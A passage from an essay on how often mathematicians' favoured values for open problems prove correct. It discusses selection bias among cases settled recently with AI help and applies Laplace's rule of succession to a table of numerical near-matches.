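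With matching digits, the bias runs the other way. Computing more digits easily exposes a false match, but a true one can go unproved for decades. Favoured ends are harder to assess. A single construction can refute a favoured value, while confirming it requires a proof that covers every possible construction, so failures may appear sooner. But as the unit distance problem shows, people may not look very hard for a refutation when an expert favours the value.

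AI has recently added many more settled cases. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, it has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026. These are not a random sample either, because they are the ones AI systems could solve. A better test would use a list fixed in advance, with the bounds, the favoured value and experts' credences for each problem. Bloom came close when he published his ten favourite Erdős problems a month before the unit distance conjecture fell, but he chose them to show how deep Erdős's problems could be, not to measure how often favoured values are right.

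For gaps below 10^-10, the table has three successes and no failures. Laplace's rule gives a credence of 80% that the next case will succeed, or 75% if E8 and the Leech lattice count as one case because their proofs are similar. Both figures are far below the near-certainty of 2004, and both ignore failures that nobody would have detected. For wide gaps and matching digits, the record supports no base rate, because the proportion of failures depends on which examples one includes.
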